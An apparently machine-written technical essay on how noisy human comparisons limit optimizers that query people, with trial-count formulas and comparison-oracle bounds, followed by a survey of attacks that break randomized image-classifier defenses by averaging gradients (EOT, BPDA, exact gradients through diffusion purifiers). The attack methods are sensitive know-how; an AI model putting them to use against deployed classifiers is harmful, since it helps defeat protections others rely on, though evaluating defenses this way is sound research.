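Vilidaite and Baker tested 40 more people, whose thresholds for telling two contrasts apart varied by a factor of four or more. The internal noise estimated from these thresholds correlated at −0.68 with agreement in a double pass, so people who seemed noisy by one method mostly seemed noisy by the other. When participants can be chosen, screening them for internal noise first would save trials during optimization.

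### Larger probes

An optimizer can counter additive noise by using larger probes. Doubling a probe doubles its effect on the internal response while the noise stays the same, so d′ doubles. This stops working if the noise grows with the probe.

Induced noise might well limit an optimizer that does not know which changes help, because it has to try random patterns, which are much like the specks in an experiment. Suppose it adds a random pattern to one copy of the omelet and subtracts it from the other, and that the pattern induces noise 1.7 times as large as its typical effect on cat-likeness. If additive noise is ten times that effect, the person picks the more cat-like copy 53% of the time on average. Doubling the pattern's strength raises this to 56%, and multiplying its original strength by ten raises it to 65%. However strong the pattern is, the average cannot exceed ½ + arctan(1/1.7)/π,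 or 67%.

Induced noise therefore matters little for small probes, where additive noise is far larger. It limits only large probes, and even then each answer is much more informative than in the 52% comparisons of Veerabadran and colleagues. Large probes also have a drawback unrelated to noise, since a change that helps when it is large may not help when it is small.

### Slow noise

Averaging reduces both additive and induced noise, unless the noise drifts slowly. Suppose each answer has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, plus a slow component with a standard deviation of 0.5 that hardly changes during a session. Averaging 100 answers from one session reduces the independent part to 0.1 but leaves the slow part at 0.5, and more answers from the same session would not reduce the slow part.

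Baker and Richard (2019), in *Dynamic properties of internal noise probed by modulating binocular rivalry*, estimated how quickly internal noise changes. In binocular rivalry, each eye is shown a different picture, and what the person sees switches between the two every few seconds. Five observers, including both researchers, viewed stripes tilted left in one eye and right in the other, and held down a button to show which they saw. The contrast of both patterns varied randomly during each 60-second trial, and the observers later saw the same variations again.

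When contrast was constant, observers reported the same pattern at the same moment in both showings 53% of the time, close to chance. The strongest contrast variations raised this to 72% when they rose and fell about once every eight seconds.

Baker and Richard then added different kinds of internal noise to a computer model of rivalry. No level of white noise, which has no slow trends, reproduced both the consistency of the reports and the time between switches. The best fit was noise with a 1/f amplitude spectrum, in which fluctuations half as fast are twice as large. Its standard deviation was equivalent to a contrast of 16%.

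If the noise in picture comparisons has a similar spectrum, answers given a few seconds apart share some of their noise, so ten repeats in a row give less information than ten independent answers. Spreading the repeats over the session would reduce this shared noise. But the spectrum may differ, because perception in rivalry switches while the stimulus stays constant, and this rarely happens with an ordinary photograph. The trials also lasted only a minute, so the experiment provides no evidence about drift over an hour.

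Forced choice cancels any drift that affects both omelets equally, but it doesn't cancel a change in the person's idea of cat-likeness, such as looking for ears at first and for fur later.

### Where the inconsistency comes from

Researchers disagree about whether the internal noise in these models represents error in the sensory signal, variation in how well people extract evidence from it, or randomness in the choice itself. Zheng, Shekhar and colleagues (2024) note in *Dissociating sensory, decisional, and metacognitive noise in perceptual decision making* that sensory and decisional noise can mimic each other in conventional experiments.

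Much of the debate about variable evidence concerns the diffusion decision model, which also predicts how long people take to answer. In this model, a person accumulates noisy evidence until the total reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer. The drift rate is the average speed at which the evidence builds up. Modelers usually also let the drift rate vary randomly between trials, because the simplest version of the model predicts that errors take as long as correct answers, when in hard tasks they are often slower.

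Critics object that this variation is only a placeholder for unidentified causes. Ratcliff, Voskuilen and McKoon tested this objection in 2018 with double-pass data from five experiments. People gave the same response to a repeated stimulus more often than expected by chance, which indicated that some of the variation came from the stimuli themselves. The researchers treated the rest as random.

The estimated share of variation that is random depends on the model. *A note on decomposition of sources of variability in perceptual decision-making* (Kang, Ratcliff and Voskuilen, 2020) reanalyzed the same data with the linear ballistic accumulator, in which evidence builds up without noise during a trial. All the variation must therefore be between trials, and the random share of it was larger than in the diffusion model.

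*Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability* (Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth, 2026) tests whether measured causes can replace the random variation in drift rate. The data came from 132 people who judged whether they had seen words before, with an average of 3,654 usable trials each. The measured causes included how common each word was, how long ago the person had studied it, and electrical activity recorded from the scalp. These explained a large amount of variation in the drift rate, but the model's estimate of the random part barely fell. Sun and colleagues conclude that something other than a varying drift rate contributes to the slow errors. The experiment tested memory, not vision, but it suggests that an optimizer could not predict much of the randomness even with scalp recordings.

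The distinction affects whether it helps to ask people to take their time. Noise within a trial averages out as a person gathers more evidence, so more cautious answers are more accurate. If the drift rate varies between trials, accuracy levels off however long the person deliberates. The limit is 69% when the drift rate's standard deviation is twice its mean, and the optimizer can only exceed it by repeating the question.

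Posterior probability matching, in which people choose each answer as often as they believe it to be correct, would require more trials. An ordinary noisy observer's edge over chance is proportional to d′ when d′ is small. For a matching observer who correctly judges how weak the evidence is, the edge is proportional to the square of d′, because this observer rarely has a strong belief and often chooses the answer that seems less likely. If both observers are 56% correct on a probe, halving the probe would leave the ordinary observer at 53% and the matching observer at 51.5%. Detecting an edge half as large takes about four times as many trials, so halving the probe multiplies the number of trials needed by about four for the ordinary observer and sixteen for the matching observer.

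The evidence from difficult detection tasks counts against matching, at least for practiced people. Besides their double-pass results, Murray and colleagues cite an experiment in which people detected symmetry with 50% efficiency while answering correctly only 60% of the time. At that accuracy, a matching observer's efficiency could not exceed 26%.

But Murray and colleagues think matching is more likely when people perceive a stimulus clearly and do not know how to classify it. They cite an experiment in which listeners sorted clearly audible tones into two overlapping categories, and a matching model described the answers well. In the cat comparison, the difference between the omelets is hard to see and it also isn't obvious what makes one more cat-like, so it resembles both kinds of task. Researchers could test for matching by halving the difference between two such pictures and measuring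 whether people's edge over chance falls to a half or a quarter of its original size.

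## How many trials the noise costs: the mathematics

An optimizer can reduce the effect of response noise by repeating the same question several times and using the majority answer. The number of repeats needed depends on the response probability. If a person picks the more cat-like omelet on 75% of trials, the majority of nine answers is right 95% of the time. At 51%, the same reliability requires about 6,800 answers.

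| Chance of picking the better picture | Sensitivity d′ | Answers for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.95 | 9 |
| 55% | 0.18 | 270 |
| 52% | 0.07 | 1,700 |
| 51% | 0.035 | 6,800 |

These figures are calculated on the assumption that answers are independent and the probability of a correct answer stays the same. Let the advantage, a, be that probability minus ½. After n answers, the share of correct ones exceeds one half by a on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/(2√n). The majority is right 95% of the time when a equals 1.64 standard deviations. For small advantages, this requires n ≈ 0.68/a² answers, so halving the advantage quadruples the number needed.

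The advantage shrinks as the optimizer's steps get smaller. For a small change it is about 0.28 d′, and d′ is roughly proportional to the size of the change. An optimizer that halves its steps needs four times as many answers per step and twice as many steps, so it needs eight times as many answers to cover the same distance.

Stopping early saves about half of the answers. At 52%, an optimizer that stops as soon as one picture leads by 37 votes is also right 95% of the time, after an average of 830 answers instead of 1,700. But choosing the 37 requires knowing the 52% in advance. *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (Jamieson, Nowak and Recht, 2012) uses a stopping rule that does not require this. The number of answers still grows as 1/a², apart from a logarithmic factor.

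The optimizer often needs fewer answers if it acts on each one instead of taking a vote before each step. Suppose each answer is right 52% of the time and the goal is to move the omelet a net hundred steps toward cat. An optimizer that takes a 95% reliable vote before each step needs about 190,000 answers. One that acts on every answer needs about 2,500, although its progress by then could easily be 50 steps more or less than a hundred. Individual wrong steps don't matter as long as the right ones outnumber them. Voting makes more sense when a mistake is hard to undo. In a binary search, for example, each answer rules out half of the remaining range, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues note that one wrong answer can leave the search far from its target.

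### Finding a direction with random probes

The omelet example assumed that the optimizer already had a change that pointed toward cat. Usually it has to find one, and the difficulty depends on the number of dimensions, d, which is the number of values it can change independently. A grayscale picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 dimensions, one per pixel.

One method uses random probes. On each trial, the optimizer generates a random pattern, adds it to one copy of the picture and subtracts it from another, and a person picks the copy that looks more like a cat. If the person picks the copy with the added pattern, the optimizer adds the pattern to a running total; otherwise, it subtracts the pattern. The part of each pattern that makes the picture more cat-like tends to enter the total with the same sign, while the rest mostly cancels out, so the total gradually lines up with the gradient.

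The cosine of the angle between the total and the gradient, C, measures how well they line up. It is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular. A small step in a direction with C = 0.5 raises cat-likeness half as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

To calculate C, let every value in the pattern come from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and let z be the pattern's component along the gradient. The answer, y, is +1 if the person picks the copy with the added pattern and −1 otherwise. It depends on the sign of z plus internal noise with standard deviation r, where r is the noise ratio for this comparison. The average of y times z is then

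α = √(2/π) / √(1 + r²).

The first factor, about 0.8, is the average size of a standard Gaussian variable, and 1/√(1 + r²) is the correlation between z and the noisy internal response. After n trials the total has a length of about nα along the gradient. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the pattern has no influence on the answer, so the total wanders at random with a standard deviation of √n. Together these directions contribute a length of about √(n(d − 1)). By Pythagoras,

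C ≈ 1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(nα²)),

and solving for n gives

n ≈ (π/2)(1 + r²)(d − 1) C²/(1 − C²).

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues use the equation for C, with a more general α, to decide how many times to query a noisy classifier. They prove that the equation becomes exact when n and d are both large. In their version, the response probability follows an S-shaped curve and a fixed share of answers flips at random. The factor 1 + r² comes from replacing their curve with the Gaussian internal noise of signal detection theory, and is not in their paper.

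The next table gives the calculated number of trials for a cosine of 0.5. The last row is for a color picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

| Dimensions | No internal noise | r = 1.3 | r = 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52 | 140 | 8,800 |
| 1,024 | 540 | 1,440 | 91,000 |
| 196,608 | 103,000 | 277,000 | 17.5 million |

A ratio of 1.3 is close to the average in Neri's collection of double-pass experiments, where the external noise was strong. If internal noise is purely additive, r = 13 describes the same person with probes a tenth as strong. The person would then pick the more cat-like copy on about 52% of trials instead of 71%, as in the experiment by Veerabadran and colleagues. The last column is therefore more realistic for barely visible changes.

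Even a person without internal noise would need 540 trials to produce one estimate for the small gray picture, because one choice between two copies reveals little about 1,024 pixels. Noise at r = 1.3 less than triples that number, while noise at r = 13 multiplies it by 170. Participants in the study by Elsayed and colleagues completed at most 950 trials each, too few for one estimate at r = 1.3. Optimization also requires new estimates as the picture changes.

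### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that cat-likeness changes linearly over the range of the probes, that the noise is Gaussian and independent from trial to trial, and that the person has no preference for either side.

Lapses increase the number of trials needed only moderately. If a person guesses at random on one trial in five, α falls by 20% and the number of trials rises by 56%, from 1,440 to about 2,250.

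A yes/no question can require far more trials than a comparison. When the optimizer shows two copies with opposite patterns, the person picks each about half the time, which is where answers are most sensitive to the probe. If it instead shows one copy and asks whether it looks like a cat, almost everyone will say no. When only 2% of answers are "yes", reaching the same r takes almost 70 times as many trials. Subtracting the average answer from each answer before adding up the patterns would reduce this to about five times as many.

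Ratings would help only a little. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) models an observer who also reports confidence, and who rarely reports high confidence when two options are close. If people could instead report their exact internal response as a number, the factor π/2 would disappear from the formula, which would save 36% of the trials, but the number would still include their internal noise.

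Larger probes reduce the number of trials needed only until induced noise dominates. At the level of induced noise that Orchard and colleagues measured for moving dots, 1,024 dimensions would require at least about 2,100 trials with any probe. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used much larger probes than an earlier attack did because small ones gave noisier answers, but the curvature of the classifier's decision boundary limited the probe size.

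### Searching fewer dimensions

Prior knowledge about the gradient can save far more trials than any adjustment to the probes. Suppose the gradient is known to be some combination of 20 given patterns. The optimizer can then build its probes from those patterns alone. A random combination of the 20 has about seven times as much of its length along the gradient as a random pattern spread over 1,024 dimensions. With probes of the same overall length, r falls from 13 to 1.8, and the number of trials needed for a cosine of 0.5 falls from 91,000 to around 40.

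Choosing 20 patterns at random gains nothing. On average they capture only about 14% of the gradient's length, so 1,700 trials would produce a cosine of 0.5 within the 20 patterns but only 0.07 with the true gradient. Spreading about 1,300 probes over all 1,024 dimensions would produce the same cosine with the true gradient.

The patterns might come from neural networks, since patterns that Veerabadran and colleagues made this way influenced people slightly. But if the networks' gradients have little in common with a person's, the search would miss most of what could change that person's answers.

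### New probes or repeated ones

With a limited number of trials, showing each pattern once is better than showing fewer patterns several times each. The running total contains errors from internal noise and from the patterns' random components in the other d − 1 directions. Repeating a pattern averages out only the internal noise, while showing new patterns averages out both.

The agreement rate, A, from a double-pass experiment gives the size of the loss. The correlation between two answers to the same probe is 2A − 1, and with k repeats of every probe the total number of trials grows by a factor of

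1 + (k − 1)(2A − 1).

At r = 1.3, agreement without a signal is 62%, so repeating each probe ten times multiplies the number of trials needed by about 3.2. An estimate that took 1,440 trials with different probes would take about 4,600 with repeats. If there were no internal noise, nine of the ten repeats would be useless and the factor would be 10.

At r = 13, agreement is 50.2%, and ten repeats waste only 3% of the trials, so repeating does little harm if the optimizer counts every answer. If it instead reduces each set of nine answers to a majority vote, it needs about 50% more trials, because a vote of five to four counts as much as nine to zero.

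It matters less whether the optimizer moves after each probe or collects many probes first. *Nonsmooth Nonconvex Optimization from Noisy Comparisons* (Chayti, El Bakkali and Saadi, 2026) shows that averaging several gradient estimates before each step, up to a limit that grows with the dimension, leaves its bound on the total number of trials at the same order.

### Why the last improvements cost the most

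A single gradient estimate is only one step of an optimization. Jamieson and colleagues asked how close any method can get to the best possible point after T noisy comparisons. They considered smooth functions with a single optimum, shaped like a rounded hill whose curvature stays between two positive limits. The observer compares two points and picks the better one with a probability of at least

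½ + μ·gap^q,

up to some maximum, where gap is the difference in height between the points and μ and q describe the observer. (They write the exponent as κ − 1.)

If q = 0, the observer has the same minimum reliability however close the two points are. The theorem then does not rule out an error that shrinks exponentially, as exp(−cT/d), where c is a constant. Jamieson and colleagues' method achieves an error of exp(−c√(T/d)), apart from logarithmic factors.

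The fast progress is easiest to explain in one dimension, with an observer who has a 75% chance of answering any question correctly. Ten halvings narrow the range about a thousandfold. With 23 repeats per question, or 230 answers in total, all ten majorities are right about 95% of the time. Narrowing the range a millionfold takes twenty halvings and, at 27 repeats each, 540 answers. Each additional digit of precision takes only slightly more answers than the one before.

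People don't behave like this, because their choices approach a coin flip as the pictures become more alike. Thurstone's law of comparative judgment, a model from 1927, adds independent Gaussian noise to the value of each option. It has the same form as the signal detection model of forced choice and corresponds to q = 1. For this case, Jamieson and colleagues prove that the error in the worst case is at least of order

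√(d/T).

Near the maximum, the remaining error is the small difference in value between the current point and the best one. The number of trials needed to detect such a difference is inversely proportional to its square, so making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many trials.

The method of Jamieson and colleagues matches this dependence on T but needs more trials in high dimensions, with an error of order d√(d/T). It searches along one coordinate at a time, repeating each comparison until the answer is clear. It could repeat a comparison between two points of equal height forever, so it uses several equally spaced points. On a curved hill, three such points cannot all have the same height, so at least one pair gives a clear answer.

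They also found that asking for numerical scores instead of comparisons does not improve the rate. If the scores have Gaussian noise, the error still cannot fall faster than √(d/T). An optimizer with noisy gradients can achieve an error proportional to 1/T, so it needs only ten times as many samples to reduce the error tenfold. In a long enough search, no method of choosing the questions can make up for the lack of gradients.

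Richtárik and Mahran (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Smooth Convex Optimization with a Comparison Oracle* that the proof of the lower bound only allows comparisons within a limited region. On a perfectly symmetrical hill, an optimizer could go outside that region and compare two points far down on opposite sides. The one closer to the summit would be much higher, so even a noisy observer would choose correctly, and the answer would help locate the summit. This probably wouldn't work with pictures, because it requires knowing the shape of the hill in advance.

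Chayti and colleagues prove a bound without that restriction. They use functions that are curved near the optimum and have straight slopes farther out, so distant comparisons are not much more informative than close ones. In high dimensions, the number of comparisons needed to find a point that small changes can hardly improve grows at least as d² and as the square of the noise.

The d² arises because each noisy answer carries at most a small amount of information about the position of the optimum. In d dimensions, each dimension gets only 1/d of that information, so the squared error in each is d times as large, and summing over all d dimensions gives another factor of d. The random-probe formula gives the same result if the overall length of the probe is fixed, because the number of trials is proportional to d(1 + r²) and r² is then proportional to d.

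In simulations, Chayti and colleagues trained a small network to predict the progression of diabetes, using computer-generated noisy comparisons of its prediction error. With 49 adjustable parameters, 180,000 comparisons reduced the error from 1.05 to 0.73, while 120,000 numerical measurements of the error reduced it to 0.48. When they increased the number of parameters from 25 to 769, the average squared size of a gradient estimate, which is mostly noise, grew 951-fold, close to the 946-fold increase that d² predicts.

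### Methods that assume exact answers

Some of the most efficient comparison methods assume an observer who never makes a mistake. Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *Function-free Optimization via Comparison Oracles*, find the direction of the gradient to within an error ε using on the order of d log(d/ε) comparisons, close to the lower bound they prove, d log(1/ε). Their method looks for d − 1 directions in which the observer's preference hardly changes, and the gradient is perpendicular to all of them.

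Richtárik and Mahran use a different method, which also assumes exact answers. It first determines whether increasing each value makes the result better or worse. A knockout tournament then finds a value with nearly the largest effect, and repeated halving measures every other effect relative to that one. By their formula, finding a direction within 3 degrees of the gradient in 1,024 dimensions takes about 15,300 comparisons, and getting within 0.3 degrees takes only 3,100 more. Even without internal noise, the random probes described above would need about 585,000 trials to get within 3 degrees and 59 million to get within 0.3 degrees, so they suit only rough estimates.

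If the observer's reliability is fixed, the exact method still works despite the noise, but it needs many more comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran repeat each comparison often enough that all the majority answers in a run are probably right. For an observer who is always at least 75% reliable, their rule gives 103 repeats per comparison, which raises the total from 15,300 to about 1.6 million. The random probes need about the same number at r = 1.3. For 0.3 degrees, the exact method would need about 1.9 million comparisons, while the probes would need almost 160 million.

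Gap-dependent noise is a bigger problem. The exact method takes very small steps so that curvature doesn't affect the answers, but people do little better than chance on such close comparisons. Richtárik and Mahran note that repetition fails when reliability approaches 50% as the options get closer, because no fixed number of repeats is enough. They list this kind of noise as an open problem for their method, and Scheinberg and Xiong leave it outside the scope of theirs. Richtárik and Mahran's full optimization method is even more demanding. Getting within 1% of the problem's natural scale requires one of its searches to be accurate to about 5 × 10⁻²³ of that scale.

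### What noisy answers can reveal

Chen, Scheinberg and Xiong (2026), in *First-Order Information from Noisy Comparison Oracles*, study an observer whose reliability changes smoothly with the gap, as in Thurstone's model. They estimate what they call the comparison gradient, which lists how quickly the response probability changes with each value. It points in the same direction as the ordinary gradient, but its length depends on both the ordinary gradient's length and the observer's noise, and comparisons alone cannot separate the two. If people choose the altered omelet 52% of the time, either the change is tiny or the people are very noisy. An optimizer designed to shift response probabilities does not need to know which.

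Estimating the comparison gradient to within an error ε takes a number of comparisons of order d²/ε⁴. The fourth power arises because shorter probes reduce the estimate's bias but increase its variance. The function's curvature creates a bias proportional to the probe's length, so to halve the error, the optimizer has to halve the length, which quadruples the variance. The variance also has to fall to a quarter of its earlier value, so the optimizer needs sixteen times as many comparisons. If the curvature changes smoothly, the bias shrinks faster and eight times as many are enough. Chen and colleagues prove that no method based on comparisons can improve on these rates. The random-probe formula avoids the extra comparisons only because it relies on a linear response, which allows the probes to stay the same size.

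Noise can provide information that exact answers lack. Chen and colleagues show this with an example involving a crowd. Suppose a change makes the omelet look clearly more cat-like to half the people and slightly less so to the other half. If everyone answered without noise, the vote would split evenly, and no number of answers would reveal that the average effect is positive. With noise, people are more consistent about strong effects than about weak ones. If d′ is 0.3 for the first group and −0.1 for the second, they choose the altered picture on 58% and 47% of trials, respectively. The overall rate is 52.8%, so an optimizer that averages over the crowd would move in the right direction.

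## Attacks that average gradients over a defense's randomness

Several defenses published between 2017 and 2019 make new random changes to the image or the network at every query. They seemed at first to stop white-box attacks, but most failed once attackers averaged gradients over the randomness.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proposed one of the simplest randomized defenses in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*. Their defense enlarges a picture of 299 by 299 pixels to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a blank frame of 331 by 331. This allows 12,528 combinations of size and position. An ordinary network then classifies the padded image.

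Xie and colleagues tested the defense against an attacker who knew how it worked but not which combination it would draw. The attacker optimized the adversarial examples against one combination. In one test, the network classified 1.1% of these examples correctly with that combination and 97.4% with a random one. The attacker had fitted the changes to one exact arrangement of pixels. In another test, enlarging the examples by a single pixel raised accuracy from 2.6% to 97.8%.

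Attacking 21 fixed combinations at once worked better, and the strongest attack of this type reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Xie and colleagues did not try to attack all 12,528 combinations, which they considered "computationally impossible". Their defense, combined with a network trained on adversarial examples, came second among 107 teams in a 2017 competition.

### The gradient of an average

Expectation over transformation (EOT) makes it unnecessary to attack every combination. Suppose the defense draws combination i with probability pᵢ, and let Lᵢ(x) be the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for picture x under that combination. The attacker wants to raise the average loss, Σ pᵢLᵢ(x). The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

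∇E[L(x)] = Σ pᵢ∇Lᵢ(x) = E[∇L(x)].

The gradient the attacker needs is therefore an average, and a random sample is enough to estimate it. The error depends on how much the gradients vary and how many the attacker samples, not on whether there are 12,528 combinations or infinitely many.

One step of the attack, with m samples, is

new x = x + α · sign( (1/m) Σ ∇L(f(tⱼ(x)), y) ),

where f is the network, y is the correct label, t₁ to tₘ are randomly drawn transformations, and α is the step size. Against random resizing, an attacker with m = 30 draws 30 combinations, applies each to the current picture and runs the network on all 30 results. Backpropagation through the network and the resizing gives 30 gradients for the original pixels. The attacker averages them and moves every color value up or down by α, according to the sign of its entry. Any value that has moved beyond the allowed limit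 goes back to the limit. The next step uses 30 new combinations.

If the average gradient entry for a pixel is only a tenth as large as its standard deviation between draws, a single draw has the right sign 54% of the time, about as unreliable as a person's answer in the cat comparison. The average of 30 draws has the right sign 71% of the time, and the remaining errors tend to cancel over hundreds of steps.

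### The defenses of 2018

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a major machine learning conference, whose designers had all argued that they withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that attacks failed because the gradients were unusable, although adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and the other partially. They call the gradients stochastic when randomness is the cause. Their attacker knew the distribution of the random draws but not the draws themselves.

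Stochastic activation pruning is a defense that randomly switches off some of the network's neurons and amplifies the others to compensate. Its designers had tested it only with attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues took many steps and averaged ten gradients at each. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, accuracy fell to 9% when the attack could change each color value by at most about 4 levels out of 255, and to 0% at 8 levels. The averaged gradient was only approximately right, because the chance of switching off a neuron depends on the picture and the equation above leaves this out, but it was evidently accurate enough for the attack to work.

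Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a classifier defended by random resizing and padding from 32.8% in earlier tests to 0%. They counted an attack on a picture as successful only if the classifier got the picture wrong ten times out of ten, so lucky random draws don't explain the result. The attack also succeeded every time when they chose the wrong label in advance. In the earlier tests, a one-step attack had reduced accuracy to 32.8%, while attacks with many steps had left it at 62.9% or higher. Athalye and colleagues treat this as a warning sign, because an attack with many steps should do at least as well as one with a single step.

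Guo and colleagues had proposed a set of image transformations as defenses, some of them random. One drops random pixels and fills them in again, and another, image quilting, rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean images. They thought hiding the random choices from the attacker was "particularly crucial". These two transformations have no usable gradient, so averaging alone could not break them. Athalye and colleagues added backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transformation forward but computes the gradient as if a simpler function had taken its place. The simplest choice is a function that leaves the picture unchanged, which works because the transformed picture still resembles the original. Guo and colleagues' strongest defense had kept over 60% accuracy in their own tests, but its accuracy fell to 0% under this attack, at the smallest size of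 change they had considered.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) discusses another defense that drops random pixels. Its designers had attacked it using BPDA but still had not averaged the gradients over the random choices.

Averaging within each step may not have been necessary, however. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) repeated the successful attacks with only one new random draw per step. The attacks still broke random resizing completely, using 200 gradients per picture instead of 30,000. They broke stochastic activation pruning with 500 instead of 5,000, and Guo and colleagues' defense 99% of the time with 1,000 instead of 30,000. Each step contains an error, but the errors differ from step to step and mostly cancel, as they do for an optimizer that acts on every answer instead of taking votes.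 So the original evaluations failed mainly because they reused a few fixed draws or stopped after one step.

Averaging gradients within each step did help against stronger randomness. Gao and colleagues attacked a classifier that adds heavy noise to its input. With 1,000 gradients, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures when it averaged ten per step and on 34.8% when it used one.

Strong randomness also makes the network misclassify ordinary pictures. Designers usually solve this by training the network on randomly transformed pictures, so that it learns to ignore the transformations. Gao and colleagues found that this training also removes much of the protection. With up to six transformations, attacks on the retrained network succeeded almost every time.

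### When averaging is not enough

The Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT), which Raff and colleagues introduced in 2019, combines many more kinds of randomness. It applies a random selection of transformations, such as blurring, cropping, color changes and JPEG compression, in random order and with random strengths. Some of them have no usable gradient, so Raff and colleagues used BPDA, training a small neural network to imitate each transformation. They reported that BaRT was 24 times as accurate under attack as earlier defenses.

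Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt BaRT and varied only how the attacker computed gradients. They used Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes, and allowed changes of up to 16 levels. All the attacks averaged over random draws. BaRT kept 52% accuracy when the attacker used the imitation networks, and 25% when the attacker used exact gradients wherever they existed and imitations for the rest. The imitations also worked less well than computing gradients as if the transformations did nothing, which left 36% accuracy.

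An imitation network could not reproduce cropping, for example, because each output pixel depended only on input pixels within about 11 pixels of it, while cropping can move part of a picture much farther. BaRT also applies several transformations in a row, so one bad imitation can make the gradient wrong for the whole chain. Averaging removes errors that differ from draw to draw, but not an error that all the draws share, so averaging more of these gradients doesn't correct their direction.

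Exact gradients were not enough either. Sitawarin and colleagues built a stronger version of BaRT from 33 differentiable transformations and tuned their strengths automatically. Ordinary EOT left the defense with 71% accuracy on Imagenette, while an improved attack left it with 6%. The improved attack averaged the network's outputs before computing the loss, and gave more weight to the parts of the gradient that agreed better between draws. It also used momentum, which carries over part of the direction from earlier steps and so averages over time. These changes reduced the effect of random variation in the gradients, but the attack still needed over 1,000 steps before accuracy stopped falling.

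AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, left the same defense with 85% accuracy. One reason is that it usually stops at the first wrong answer, which a randomized classifier may give by chance. An attack on such a classifier has to continue until wrong answers are likely.

The tuned version of BaRT still kept 30% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the improved attack, but two networks without randomness, trained on adversarial examples, kept 45–47%. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues attacked a version of BaRT that used its original transformations, including those without gradients. Their attack combined averaging with momentum and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 3% with one transformation, 15% with five and 44% with ten. Some of the 44% may be real protection, and some may reflect poor gradients, which accumulate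 errors as more transformations are chained. When *DRIFT* (2025) tested BaRT with four other networks, BaRT's accuracy under attack dropped close to zero.

### Diffusion-based purification

Most recent work concerns purification, which is meant to remove an attacker's changes before classification. DiffPure, the best-known example, adds random noise to a picture, meant to drown out the attacker's changes. It then removes the noise in many small steps using a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures.

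Computing exact gradients takes a lot of memory here because backpropagation must pass through every step and normally stores all the intermediate results. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) tried this on a similar purifier with 1,500 steps and ran out of memory after 150. Because of this memory requirement, many earlier evaluations used approximate gradients.

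According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), attacks can treat blurring and JPEG compression as if they left the picture unchanged and still work fairly well, but this approximation is poor for diffusion models, which change even clean pictures too much. In Du and colleagues' tests, DiffPure kept 86% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against this kind of attack, even though the attack averaged 20 gradients per step.

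Du and colleagues got exact gradients by storing only the intermediate pictures and recomputing each step when the gradient passes back through it, which roughly doubles the running time. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) used a similar method in *DiffBreak* and found errors in all the earlier implementations they examined. They also attacked MimicDiffusion, which generates a new picture from pure noise and uses the original only to guide the process. The first evaluation of MimicDiffusion omitted this guidance from the gradient, although the attacker's changes can affect the answer only through it.

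The table compares the original evaluations with attacks that use exact gradients and averaging. Du and colleagues ran the first four attacks, averaging 20 gradients per step, and Kassis and colleagues ran the last, averaging 128. The limit was 8 levels for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet, a set of larger photographs.

| Defense | Pictures | Accuracy in the original evaluation | Accuracy with exact gradients |
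|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | CIFAR-10 | 71% | 42% |
| DiffPure, ResNet-50 classifier | ImageNet | 41% | 22% |
| DiffPure, WideResNet-50-2 classifier | ImageNet | 44% | 34% |
| Energy-based purifier | CIFAR-10 | 55% | 6% |
| MimicDiffusion | CIFAR-10 | 93% | 26% |

Other groups have obtained similar results for DiffPure. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) cites two estimates of about 46% on CIFAR-10 and a much lower estimate, 16.8%, from a test that controlled the randomness. DiffPure thus does about as well as the two adversarially trained networks in Sitawarin and colleagues' comparison, though the classifiers differ.

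The results also depend on how researchers count errors. When Du and colleagues repeated an evaluation on the same 60 pictures, accuracy ranged from 48% to 58% with one purification per picture and from 55% to 58% with 50. Kassis and colleagues attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 and found 39% accuracy when the classifier took a majority vote over ten purifications, but 17% when one wrong answer at any point in the attack counted as a success for the attacker. The stricter measure suits a login system that lets an attacker try repeatedly, while the majority vote better indicates whether the attack shifted the response probability.

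Researchers disagree about whether averaging is the right strategy against diffusion purification. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue in *DiffHammer* that different purifications can produce gradients that point in different directions, so the average may be useless. Their attack concentrates on the purifications that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues reran it with corrected gradients and found little benefit. Under majority voting, it beat plain averaging by 3 pictures out of 256 against DiffPure and did clearly worse against another purifier. This suggests that faulty gradients caused much of the apparent problem with averaging, at least for these two defenses.

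Kassis and colleagues also tried changes that vary smoothly across the picture, which random noise does not mask as easily. These reduced accuracy under majority voting to between 0% and 3% for both purifiers. The attack used a measure of visible similarity rather than a limit on how much each pixel could change, so the result is not directly comparable with the table.

These attacks take a lot of computation. In *Keep It Real* (2025), attacking 64 pictures took two days on two high-end graphics processors, even though the purifier was a weakened version with only nine steps. Du and colleagues report that 100 attack steps can take several days. Researchers therefore test few pictures and average few gradients, and stronger attacks might lower the figures further.

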